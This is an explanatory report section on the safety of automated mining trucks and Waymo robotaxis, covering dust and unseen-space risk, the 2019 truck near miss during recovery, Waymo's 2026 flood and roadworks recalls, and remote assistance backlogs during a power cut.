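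To reduce the warnings, Huemer and colleagues propose large distance margins for people and anything that moves, and small ones for fixed objects. This would avoid having to choose one setting for every obstacle, as in the fleet example. But it would depend on correct classification, because a system that mistook a worker standing still for a post would apply the small margin.

### Driving through dust and unseen space

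A dust cloud reflects some lidar pulses, so it can look solid, and it hides whatever is behind it. A system that assumes the hidden space is empty may drive into an obstacle there, while one that assumes it is occupied will stop at every cloud.

Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *UnsDrive*, give unseen space a category of its own. Their planning software for mine vehicles divides the surroundings into small cells and checks in how many of the last N lidar sweeps a pulse either hit something in a cell or passed through it. If that happened in n sweeps, the cell's visibility is V = n/N. A separate model estimates from camera images the probability p that the cell contains an obstacle. Leaving aside how the software combines cells at different heights, the risk of driving through one is

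r = Vp + α(1 − V)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily unseen space counts. During training, the software learns to avoid paths on which r exceeds a tolerance.

If the lidar has observed a cell behind a dust cloud in one sweep out of five, V is 0.2. With p = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the cell's risk is 0.42, compared with 0.1 in clear air. The vehicle therefore has a reason to avoid the cell even though it has detected nothing there. The higher α is, the less readily the vehicle drives into unseen space, so choosing α involves the same trade-off as choosing the sensitivity setting in the fleet example.

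Under this formula, dust can lower the risk assigned to a probable obstacle that the system has only partly seen. With p at 0.9, the risk is 0.9 in clear air but only 0.58 at the same low visibility. The dust cloud itself also causes difficulty, because a pulse that bounces off dust counts as a hit and makes the cell visible. The camera model then has to recognise that the cloud is not solid.

Zeng and colleagues tested the software in a simulator of open-pit mines that can vary dust, visibility and road surface. The vehicle reached its destination in 68.6% of runs, against 58.3% for the best of the four other methods they tried. The success rate was 55.1% without the treatment of unknown space and two related components, and adding the unknown category alone raised it to 63.9%. This is good evidence that the category helps in the simulator, but little evidence about false trips. A run could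 fail because the vehicle collided, left the road for too long or ran out of time, and the success rate does not separate vehicles that drove dangerously from those that stopped too often.

All of these experiments were simulated, and Zeng and colleagues describe tests on physical mining trucks as future work. The forklift was tested in real dust, which still triggered its collision avoidance system. Huemer and colleagues also tried it successfully at other sites, including an artificial rain facility, but did not measure its performance there. Caterpillar's claim about dust comes from working mines and would be the most relevant field evidence for haul trucks if the company had published figures for both false stops and missed obstacles.

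## Stopped haul trucks that moved while people were recovering them

An automated haul truck stops when it loses its network signal, and if it does not start again, someone may have to drive out and board it. On 29 December 2019, at an open pit in Western Australia, two operators were about to board a pair of stopped trucks when both drove forward. Nobody was hurt. DMIRS, the state's mining regulator at the time, published the fullest account, *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), almost 17 months later.

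### From a failed trailer to a moving truck

A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the trucks broke down, so light vehicles nearby lost contact with the control system. The system no longer received their positions, so it kept a protective zone around each vehicle and held any truck whose path entered a zone. After ten seconds without contact, a vehicle driving at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 111 m of its last reported position, so such a zone may have to be large. DMIRS calls the zone a "safety bubble" but does not explain how the system sets its size.

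Two trucks stopped because of these zones, and staff misread the reason.

| Event | State of the trucks and control system | What staff believed |
|---|---|---|
| The trailer fails | Light vehicles lose contact; the two trucks stay connected | Manned vehicles and trucks have all lost contact |
| The trucks stop | Protective zones hold them in exception mode, with their last command still stored | The trucks have stopped because they are offline |
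| Operators go out to recover the trucks | No change | The trucks cannot resume automated driving |
| Staff start to deactivate vehicles in the area | The remaining zones still hold the trucks | Deactivating vehicles is safe because the trucks cannot move |
| Staff deactivate the last vehicle that had lost contact | No zone is left, so the trucks return to automated mode | The operators can board |
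| Each truck sounds its horn twice and drives forward | The trucks carry out their last command | The operators realise that the trucks are live |

One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

The mistake was easy to make. A truck that has lost its signal looks the same from outside as one that is waiting for a lost vehicle, and these two had stopped near a failed trailer. The regulator's first summary of the incident, which Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, also said that the trucks had lost communication. Investigators later established that they had not.

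Deactivating the vehicles gave staff no clue either. A single remaining zone can be enough to hold a truck, so nothing visible would have happened until the last zone disappeared. DMIRS does not say whether the person who deactivated the last vehicle knew that the operators had reached the trucks.

Boarding the trucks would have been risky even if staff had been right, because a technician repairing the trailer might have restored the signal and set the trucks moving while someone was boarding.

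### Why a paused truck is unsafe to approach

In exception mode, a protective condition keeps the truck's brakes on, and the truck may resume driving when that condition clears. For the two operators, the condition was a setting that someone else could change remotely.

DMIRS contrasts a truck in exception mode with a suspended truck, which it implies is safe to approach, but it does not define "suspended". ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), a safety standard for automated machines on work sites, contains two definitions that help clarify the term. A machine in a "halted state" has stopped completely and needs an operator's action before it can resume. A machine in "approach mode" will not move "without on-board intervention".

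A controller who cannot see a halted truck might restart it while someone is on its ladder, but a truck in approach mode does not move until somebody on board acts. If "suspended" at a particular mine means only "halted", boarding is safe only until someone in the control room lifts the suspension.

ISO requires an operator to restart machines after someone uses an emergency control to stop all those in the area or within range of a portable device. That requirement does not cover a truck that pauses for a nearby vehicle. Letting such a truck restart by itself makes sense because trucks meet other traffic all day, and a controller would otherwise have to release each one. But this relies on people staying in their vehicles.

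Workers are supposed to tell these states apart by the truck's mode lights. ISO recommends flashing blue for automated mode and flashing green for manual. Without the green light, a worker couldn't tell whether an unlit truck was in manual mode or had a broken lamp. ISO also requires an indication of approach mode but recommends no separate signal for a paused truck. A paused truck that follows ISO's recommendations would presumably keep flashing blue, so the worker has to trust the light even though the truck looks parked.

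The current edition is ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which was confirmed in 2024. The main changes listed in the foreword to the French version, *Engins de terrassement et exploitation minière* (2019), include adapted braking and steering tests and more information on cybersecurity, but not mode lights or approach mode.

### What caused the near miss

DMIRS names three direct causes. The operators tried to board trucks that were not under their control, they did not recognise exception mode, and deactivating the light vehicles allowed the trucks to resume moving.

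The contributory causes include the operators not looking at the mode lights and people at the mine not clearly understanding what the trucks would do in each mode. DMIRS also says that earlier communication faults "may have desensitised" the operators to the danger. It gives no evidence for this, such as a count of earlier faults, but it is plausible, since frequent false stops can make people complacent in a similar way.

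The equipment and the way the mine had set it up also contributed. The network had little redundancy, so the loss of one trailer was enough to disrupt the area. Staff could override functions that the designers had intended as critical safety controls. The trucks also failed to detect a person about to board. DMIRS does not explain why, but it means that operators could not rely on obstacle detection as a final safeguard.

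These matter at least as much as the failure to check the lights. Even a worker who usually checks the light may sometimes forget, and in this case nothing else would have held the truck.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that the operators lost control of the situation even though every system worked as designed. That is slightly too strong, since the trailer did fail, but the trucks apparently followed their rules. A risk analysis limited to broken truck parts would have missed the danger. The review recommends adding methods like System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines when an ordinary control action becomes unsafe. For example, deactivating a light vehicle is harmless when nobody is near a held truck but could kill someone standing in front of the truck's wheels.

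### Other confusions over who was driving

Before a collision on 3 October 2018, an automated truck had stopped on a pit ramp, and the mine had created a single lane so that other automated trucks could pass it. A worker took control of the stopped truck, started it and drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck. The control system did not yet have the position of the truck the worker was driving. The two trucks made contact and stopped.

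According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the restarted truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab showed the driver that it was not yet doing so. The driver also could not see the passing truck coming from behind, and that truck could not stop in time.

Keeping a lane open lets trucks use the ramp during a recovery, but it puts them beside the one about to pull out. The mine could have held the passing trucks back for the short time between the restart and the first confirmed position report.

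On 11 February 2019, an automated truck reversed slowly into another at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. Accounts differ over which truck a Wi-Fi outage had stopped. According to the news report that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, it had stopped the truck that later reversed. When the signal returned, that truck stayed where it was after its lidar detected the other truck behind it, but then it reversed.

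In *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* (Burton, 2019), the company's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, says the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt this and suspect a communication error between the truck and the control room. The outage alone is a poor explanation, because if the truck stopped when it lost its signal, it presumably had one again when it reversed. That leaves unexplained why it moved after detecting an obstacle. A person may have cleared the obstacle by mistake, or the software may have stopped registering it, but the published accounts don't contain enough information to determine the cause.

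AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*, a trade press article, repeats a report that the back corner of the moving truck smashed into the other truck's cab. Fortescue said nobody had been at risk. That was true of this collision because the cab was empty, but the cab is where a recovery worker would have sat.

A person on board can also take control without meaning to. On 19 June 2014, a check driver was calibrating an automated truck on a haul road and accidentally switched it to manual mode. Fifteen seconds later, the truck mounted a windrow. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues do not give its speed, but at 30 km/h it would have covered 125 m in that time. The driver apparently thought the automated driving system was still steering, so neither the driver nor the system steered the truck during those 15 seconds. Nobody was injured, and the mine suspended the automated fleet.

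At the 2019 near miss, the operators thought the automated system was out of action when it was about to drive. The check driver made the opposite mistake. A clear display of the mode would help with both errors, but it would not have prevented the ramp collision, where the driver correctly believed the truck was in manual mode. That driver also needed to know whether the rest of the fleet could detect the truck.

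### What mine staff say about the work

For *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 employees at a mine in Western Australia about how driverless trucks had changed their jobs. The tasks left to people included clearing detected objects, building virtual models of the mine and calling trucks into the loading area. Pascoe and colleagues concluded that such work requires local adaptations for situations the design does not cover.

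Deactivating light vehicles during the network failure may have been this kind of adaptation. It made sense if the trucks were offline, and it may have caused no trouble during an earlier fault.

Other interviews suggest why the control room may not catch such a mistake. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite research in which supervisors had to deal with network outages, sliding trucks and breakdowns while already busy monitoring the fleet. In a study by Chirgwin, also cited in the review, several controllers had expected automation to make their work easier, but it increased their workload. Some worked up to six hours, or even a whole shift, without a break, often because nobody could replace them. They also had to write reports by hand on events that the fleet system could record.

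Messages reach controllers by radio, by telephone and in person. A worker in the pit cannot tell whether the controller is already listening to someone else, and may not realise how long a request takes to carry out. During an outage, a message that someone is about to board a truck is one of many the controller has to handle. The worker who sent it may assume that the truck is secure before the controller has done anything.

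### What a safe recovery needs

NSW Resources' *Autonomous mobile mining plant*, a guideline for mines in New South Wales, warns that automation reduces the risks to some workers but exposes others to different ones. Recovery workers are in the second group. Before they approach a truck, they need confirmation that it is isolated, a way to see its mode from a safe distance, and one person in charge of releasing it.

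Once a truck is isolated, no new command, returning signal or cleared obstacle can move it. In the 2019 near miss, the controller could have first ordered both trucks to suspend. If the trucks had acknowledged the order, staff would have known that they were online, and the trucks would no longer have been able to resume. If a truck does not acknowledge the order, workers need another way to immobilise it before they climb on, such as a switch they can reach from the ground or a portable stop device that does not depend on the failed network.

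In its 2015 code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum tells mines to address recovery procedures and to isolate work areas with "physical and virtual demarcation". It also lists "accessing or checking autonomous equipment that has failed" as a risk. The code leaves the steps to each mine, so a recovery procedure could satisfy its wording without mentioning exception mode.

The code defines a mode indicator but prescribes no lights, whereas ISO recommends colours and requires an indication that the machine is in approach mode. After the near miss, DMIRS told mines to make sure that safe states are "clearly defined and recognisable in the field". A light helps only if the worker knows which truck to look at and what each colour means, so the worker could tell the controller the truck's number and the colour of its light before walking up to it.

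Both documents are weakest on who is responsible for releasing a stopped machine. The code calls for procedures for "checking, clearing and acknowledging" a change of mode and warns against remote restarts by someone who is unaware of the situation, but it does not put one named person in charge. ISO's clauses on stop systems require an operator to restart the machine but do not specify which operator, or whether that person has to check with the crew beside it.

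In many industries, each maintenance worker puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch, and the machine cannot start until every worker has removed their own. A mine could do something similar in software, with a hold that only the leader of the recovery crew can lift, after accounting for everyone. Such a hold would have kept the trucks from moving when the last light vehicle was deactivated. The leader should also have authority over passing traffic, so that a recovered truck does not pull out before its position appears on the control system.

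Emergency crews need the same protection but may know less about the trucks. Under the code, a member of the automated mining team should brief them and may have to escort them to the scene. A mine can enforce this because it controls who enters, but a police officer who has to move a robotaxi may have had no briefing.

Under the code, mines must report a truck that starts "while 'all clear' not in place", but they need not report one that fails to start. The regulator therefore learns of some recoveries that go wrong but doesn't know how many go smoothly, so its incident summaries can't be used to work out how risky a typical recovery is.

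DMIRS also told mines to consider ways of moving a stopped truck without boarding it, such as remote driving or a "follow me" mode, in which the truck presumably follows a lead vehicle. Remote driving needs a good radio link, so it may be unavailable when a network failure has stopped the truck. Remote driving might have worked at the 2019 near miss, because the two trucks involved had never lost their connection.

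## Waymo's flooded roads and closed motorway ramps, 2026

In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly changed where and when its cars drove after some had driven into deep water and active roadworks. A mine operator can close a wet ramp to all traffic, but Waymo operates on public streets, so when a street floods or a road crew closes a motorway ramp, it can control only its own cars.

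Both problems led to recalls. In the United States, a recall begins when a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it can carry out a recall by changing their software or the rules for using them.

### From the San Antonio flood to the recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. A news report quoted in the Off the Kuff blog post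 *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* calls it the city's second recent case of a Waymo car struggling with flooding.

The defect Waymo reported is that a car on a higher-speed road may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that could be too flooded to cross. The car missed a limit of its operating conditions, but unlike the haul trucks that slid on wet ramps, it had detected the danger in advance, and its software responded wrongly.

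Waymo left the cause field on the form blank, so it is unclear why the defect appeared only on higher-speed roads. Perhaps the software gave more weight on those roads to the danger of stopping in front of fast traffic.

On the day of the flood, Waymo restricted driving when and where such roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 cars, almost the entire fleet.

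The restrictions narrowed the cars' ODD, but only as an interim remedy. When the recall began, Waymo had announced no repair to the way the cars respond to deep water. According to the version of the form dated 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), has the heading "Remedy Not Supplied" and requires an amended report describing the remedy. It is not clear whether Waymo has filed one since.

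### Why a car can't easily judge a flood

A camera can detect the surface of standing water but usually not the road underneath, especially if the water is muddy. Still water also hampers lidar, because it reflects much of a low-angled laser pulse away from the scanner. The car's map doesn't help it find the flood, because the lanes and kerbs haven't moved.

Two pools that look the same can differ greatly in depth. Suppose each covers 30 m of road and is deepest in the middle. If the road falls by 0.5% from the edge of the water to the middle, the pool is 7.5 cm deep. If it falls by 4%, as it might under a bridge, the pool is 60 cm deep. A car whose map included road heights could calculate the depth this way after detecting the water's edge, but the calculation would not show how fast the water was moving or whether the road had washed away. AccuWeather notes that shallow-looking water can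 also hide stalled vehicles.

A car in floodwater can go out of control well before it floats. If a two-tonne car has an underside of 8 m² and no water leaks in, water 10 cm above the underside pushes up with a force equal to the weight of 0.8 tonnes. The tyres then carry only 60% of the car's weight and have correspondingly less grip. The car floats when the water is 25 cm above the underside. Any current also pushes the car sideways.

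Slowing down is the right response to a shallow puddle because it reduces spray and the risk of skidding. A car that stopped for every puddle would constantly stop unnecessarily, and on a fast road another vehicle might hit it from behind. Slowing also gives the car time to detect other vehicles crossing or a kerb above the water. But if it reaches the water's edge and still can't determine the depth, it has to stop or turn around.

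That decision has to come early enough for the car to stop. At 40 mph on a level road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car needs about 41 m to stop once it starts braking.

### Narrowing the ODD without new software

Waymo made its interim changes through weather rules and maps. A weather rule stops cars from using certain roads when rainfall, a forecast or an official alert reaches a set level. A map exclusion removes a road from the routes the car can plan, either permanently or while a weather rule is active. For example, an operator might leave a 40 mph underpass open in dry weather and exclude it whenever heavy rain is likely. The operator can introduce such a rule within hours because the car doesn't have to recognise floods on roads it avoids.

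The third and bluntest option is to pause the whole service. Waymo stopped its San Antonio service in late April, and by mid-May its cars were driving there again without riders. After floods in Atlanta and forecasts of more rain across the South, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. Service had resumed in some of these cities by the time AccuWeather reported the pauses.

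All these measures depend on timing. Let a be the time from the start of a downpour to the trigger, c the time it then takes to get cars away from the danger, and f the time until the road floods. The rule protects a car only if

a + c < f

Lowering the trigger reduces *a* but also closes roads on more days when no flood comes. Keeping fewer cars on the road should reduce *c*. A pause doesn't reduce *c* to zero, because a car that is already out may have to drive along flooding streets to reach a safe place.

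### What happened in Atlanta

On 20 May, heavy rain and drains clogged with debris flooded streets across Atlanta. An empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and stood there for about an hour before it was recovered, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo said that the National Weather Service had not yet issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* adds that Waymo's other internal triggers had not taken effect either. The road flooded before the trigger took effect, so a was already larger than f.

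In *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, describes riding in another car that day. Her 20-minute trip took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times.

The car first went into a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a stop and got itself out after five to ten minutes. It then got stuck under a bridge in the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars were getting through on the left. An agent reversed it out again.

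Knudsen's account suggests a wider problem than the one in the recall. The new restrictions may not have covered the car park, since it is not a higher-speed road. On the second occasion the car apparently didn't slow down, and Knudsen thought it could not sense the water ahead. The San Antonio car had detected the water and slowed. One passenger's account can't establish what the sensors detected, but failing to detect water would need a different repair from failing to stop for it.

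The stop in the car park also shows how a minimal risk manoeuvre can go wrong in a flood. Pulling off the road is normally sensible, but in heavy rain the nearest place to pull over may be lower than the road.

It is also unclear whether the agents reversed the car by remote driving or remote assistance, and Knudsen may have had no way to tell.

Waymo said that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were temporarily delayed. It also said that weather service alerts were just one of several inputs, which is a fair answer to the charge that it waited for a warning. But weather data describe whole districts, so they can miss a single street flooded by a blocked drain. Map exclusions can cover underpasses that flood often, but not every street where a drain might block. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no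 weather rule would catch, and Waymo did not answer.

Waymo said it had tracked the storm that hit San Francisco on 18 November and cut its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, another broke down elsewhere in the city, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 am. Running fewer cars reduces the number that can get stuck, but it doesn't help the remaining cars deal with water.

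In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, an outside commentator named Smith says Waymo needs more data on floods, probably from a lot of driving or supervised manual driving. Pausing the service during storms keeps passengers out of danger but also gives Waymo fewer chances to collect that data, unless it sends out cars with drivers.

### Past the signs and between the cones

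Waymo's second recall of the year, in June, concerned motorway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), again based on Waymo's account, lists 13 incidents in two groups.

In Phoenix, Arizona, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo limited motorway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars identify closures.

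On 18 May seven cars already on the motorway in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones that separated the open lane from the roadworks. Waymo attributes this to the cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It does not identify the other hazards.

Planning software often gives each possible path a penalty score and picks the path with the lowest score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing a line of cones adds 5 points and staying close behind a braking vehicle adds 8. The car will then drive between the cones even if the software has recognised them correctly. Raising the cone penalty above 8 would keep the car in its lane, but might also stop it from using an empty closed lane to avoid a serious crash. Waymo has not published its own numbers.

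In May, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a construction zone. Slade told a television station, in an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2026), that the car was going 70 mph towards what they thought were trucks and police, and that nobody answered their calls. Without a remote helper, he could do little. "You can't jump into the seat," he said. The car eventually left the motorway and stopped in a residential area, where a company representative called them.

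Waymo restricted motorway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars, all with the fifth-generation system, which could drive on motorways without a driver. This time Waymo had a remedy, new software that it began installing on 16 June. It started to return cars to motorways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

The software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned roadworks in advance, and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered them.

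### The closed lanes of autumn

Incidents in closed lanes continued after the June remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites new recall documents that list eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco motorway, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

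California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" and said the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective measures that followed the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped driverless motorway service in the rest of the country but planned to keep testing with specialists behind the wheel.

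Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, for 4,488 cars. As with the floods, it restricted the ODD first and was still working on the repair. A second recall filed that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed the software update for it.

The autumn incidents show that the June software was insufficient, though it may still have helped. Checking this would require knowing how many closures the cars met before and after the update, and how many they handled correctly. NHTSA is asking a similar question about the software Waymo installed after its earlier school bus recall.

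Waymo said the incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries, but 11 entries into them are too few to show that such entries are safe. If each had carried an independent 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. The true risk may be much lower.

### A limit to sense and a limit to read

Road crews mark closures with signs and cones for drivers to read. They often plan closures well ahead, so an operator can get the location and times from the road authority and remove the ramp from its map before the closure begins. Flash floods are unplanned, and their depth is unmarked. Map exclusions should therefore work better for planned roadworks than for floods, as long as the authority's information is right and reaches the operator in time.

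In Phoenix, signs marked the ramp closures, but the cars drove as if the ramps were open. The 2014 mine collision involved the reverse problem, an intersection that existed in the control system but had no markings on the ground. In both cases, the remedy includes making the digital map match the road.

To recognise a closure, software has to treat a line of cones as a single barrier. The gaps between cones can be wide enough for a car, because crews expect drivers to understand that the whole line is closed. Software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle may find a drivable path between two of them. The car can then keep going at full speed towards the people working behind the cones, whereas a deep flood will stop a car even if its software doesn't recognise the hazard.

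Neither floods nor roadworks can be treated as purely a problem of sensing or of interpretation. The San Antonio car sensed the water but made the wrong decision, so better sensors alone would not have been enough. The Phoenix cars failed to recognise the signs, and both kinds of error may have been involved in the Bay Area. Better sign recognition would not help a car that recognises a closure but gives priority to another hazard.

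### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo had these failures despite a good reported crash record. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), Waymo's data from 170 million driverless miles indicate that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Rivers cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo made both comparisons itself, and the results depend on which human drivers, roads and crashes it chose for the benchmark.

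The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. Both can be true if the cars drive many more miles. The analysis supports Waymo's claim that it is improving, but doesn't independently confirm that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers.

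Waymo's crash record may not reflect the failures that led to its recalls. A car that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone adds to Waymo's mileage but not to its crash count. Dangerous conditions can also be too rare to change the average noticeably. If one mile in 100,000 were outside the ODD, and a crash were 100 times as likely on that mile, the overall crash rate would rise by only about 0.1%.

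Waymo has few known incidents for a company that provides more than half a million trips a week. It lists 13 entries into roadworks between 11 April and 18 May, or about one for every 200,000 trips. The rate per motorway trip must be higher, since many trips never use a motorway. Waymo also mentions "other events" that it does not list.

But the incidents came in clusters, with five cars on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a confusing closure that misleads one car may mislead the next, whereas human drivers vary in how they read it. Waymo could use the cars' shared map to limit the damage if it noticed the first car's mistake quickly and closed that stretch of road before other cars reached it.

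## Remote assistance in the San Francisco power cut and at stopped school buses

A problem that affects many Waymo cars at once can overload the remote assistants who help them. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Three weeks later, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistant. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

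### From the car's question to the answer

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff advise a truck when it requests help, for example at an unusual road closure, but cannot drive it. Waymo described a similar system in its letter to Markey.

A Waymo car requests remote assistance when it meets an ambiguous situation, such as cones that might close either of two lanes. It may do this as an extra check even when the automated driving system could confidently proceed. Nobody watches the car until it sends a request. Software then assigns the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question.

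According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the remote assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. This gives the assistant much more information than a mine controller gets from a radio message about a stopped haul truck.

The answer may be a single word. In the cone example, the assistant only has to confirm which lane the cones close. Assistants can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path. Some requests, such as checking that the car is clean, have little to do with driving.

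The automated driving system can delay following a remote assistant's advice or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, the system waited before following a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. If a car remains stuck, roadside staff go to it.

Waymo also told Markey that it had never used remote driving. So when agents backed a car out of floodwater in Atlanta three months later, they probably proposed a path in reverse, which the car followed.

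The car's ability to reject advice protects best against an unsafe path, because its sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. It protects much less against a wrong answer to a question the system could not answer on its own.

### About 70 people for 3,000 cars

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The 70 include a US team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 may be free for ordinary questions.

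A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 m in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 m in 250 milliseconds. The whole exchange, including the time the assistant needs to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Markey also asked for the worst case, but Waymo did not give it.

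*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, criticises Waymo for using assistants overseas, partly because of the longer communication delay. It cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters much less for advice than for remote driving, because the assistant needs several seconds to look at the scene anyway. The wait for a free assistant can be far longer.

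All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. Waymo argued that people can learn little about its cars from the number of requests, because the cars resolve most requests on their own. That is a fair objection to a raw count, but Markey also asked how often a person's input changes a car's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that figure too.

The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often assistants answer questions from the cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, which is an assumed figure, 70 assistants can give 8,400 answers an hour. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour on average, so assistants could answer at most one question for every 2.8 miles. The real rate is probably much lower, because the company needs spare assistants for when several cars get stuck at once.

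### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Nearly a third of San Francisco lost power on a Saturday. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then crosses in order of arrival. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

A Waymo car sometimes sends remote staff a confirmation request before it crosses an intersection where the traffic lights are out. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During the San Francisco power cut, the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

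A remote check can be justified when the signals at a large junction are out. With several lanes on each side, it may be unclear who arrived first, and some drivers won't wait their turn. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions that day, and a car there had to follow the officer instead of the four-way-stop rule.

Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Its account does not state how many cars had stopped in traffic or how long they had waited for responses to their requests. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on a news aggregator, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Both figures are second-hand, and the 63 would not include cars that stopped for ten minutes and then drove on. Calculating a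 success rate from the 7,000 crossings would also require the number of signals at which cars got stuck.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that emergency crews were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance, according to Blasting News (2026). Waymo said it had improved its ability to bring in extra staff during a crisis but gave no numbers.

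A commentator at Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Remote assistance that treats each car separately may do little to clear such a jam. If the third car in a line sends the first request, answering it promptly won't get that car moving, because the two cars in front are still stuck. An assistant who could see the whole line on a map would start with the car at the front.

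A car that waits for an answer may be safe from a collision but still disrupt traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the idea of a minimal risk condition assumes other traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. In one of its examples, robotaxis stopped in the road during a power cut and other drivers had to swerve around them. Drivers can usually do that on a quiet street, but on a street that is already full, the stopped car lengthens the queue behind it.

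### How quickly a queue builds

Invented numbers show how little it takes to overload the assistants. Suppose 70 assistants each spend 30 seconds on a request, so together they clear 8,400 an hour. If 1,000 cars each send ten requests an hour, 10,000 arrive. After one hour, 1,600 requests are still waiting. If the assistants answer in order of arrival, the newest one waits

1,600 / 8,400 hours ≈ 11 minutes

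The wait grows by another 11 minutes with each additional hour. A wait that long is thousands of times longer than the transmission delay that Markey's office criticised.

On an ordinary day, the same cars might send two requests an hour each, or about 33 a minute in total. If each car needs help independently of the others, a busy minute might bring 50 requests. The assistants can clear 140 a minute, so chance alone would practically never overload them. Staffing based on ordinary days doesn't account for a power cut, which gives hundreds of cars the same reason to send a request at the same time.

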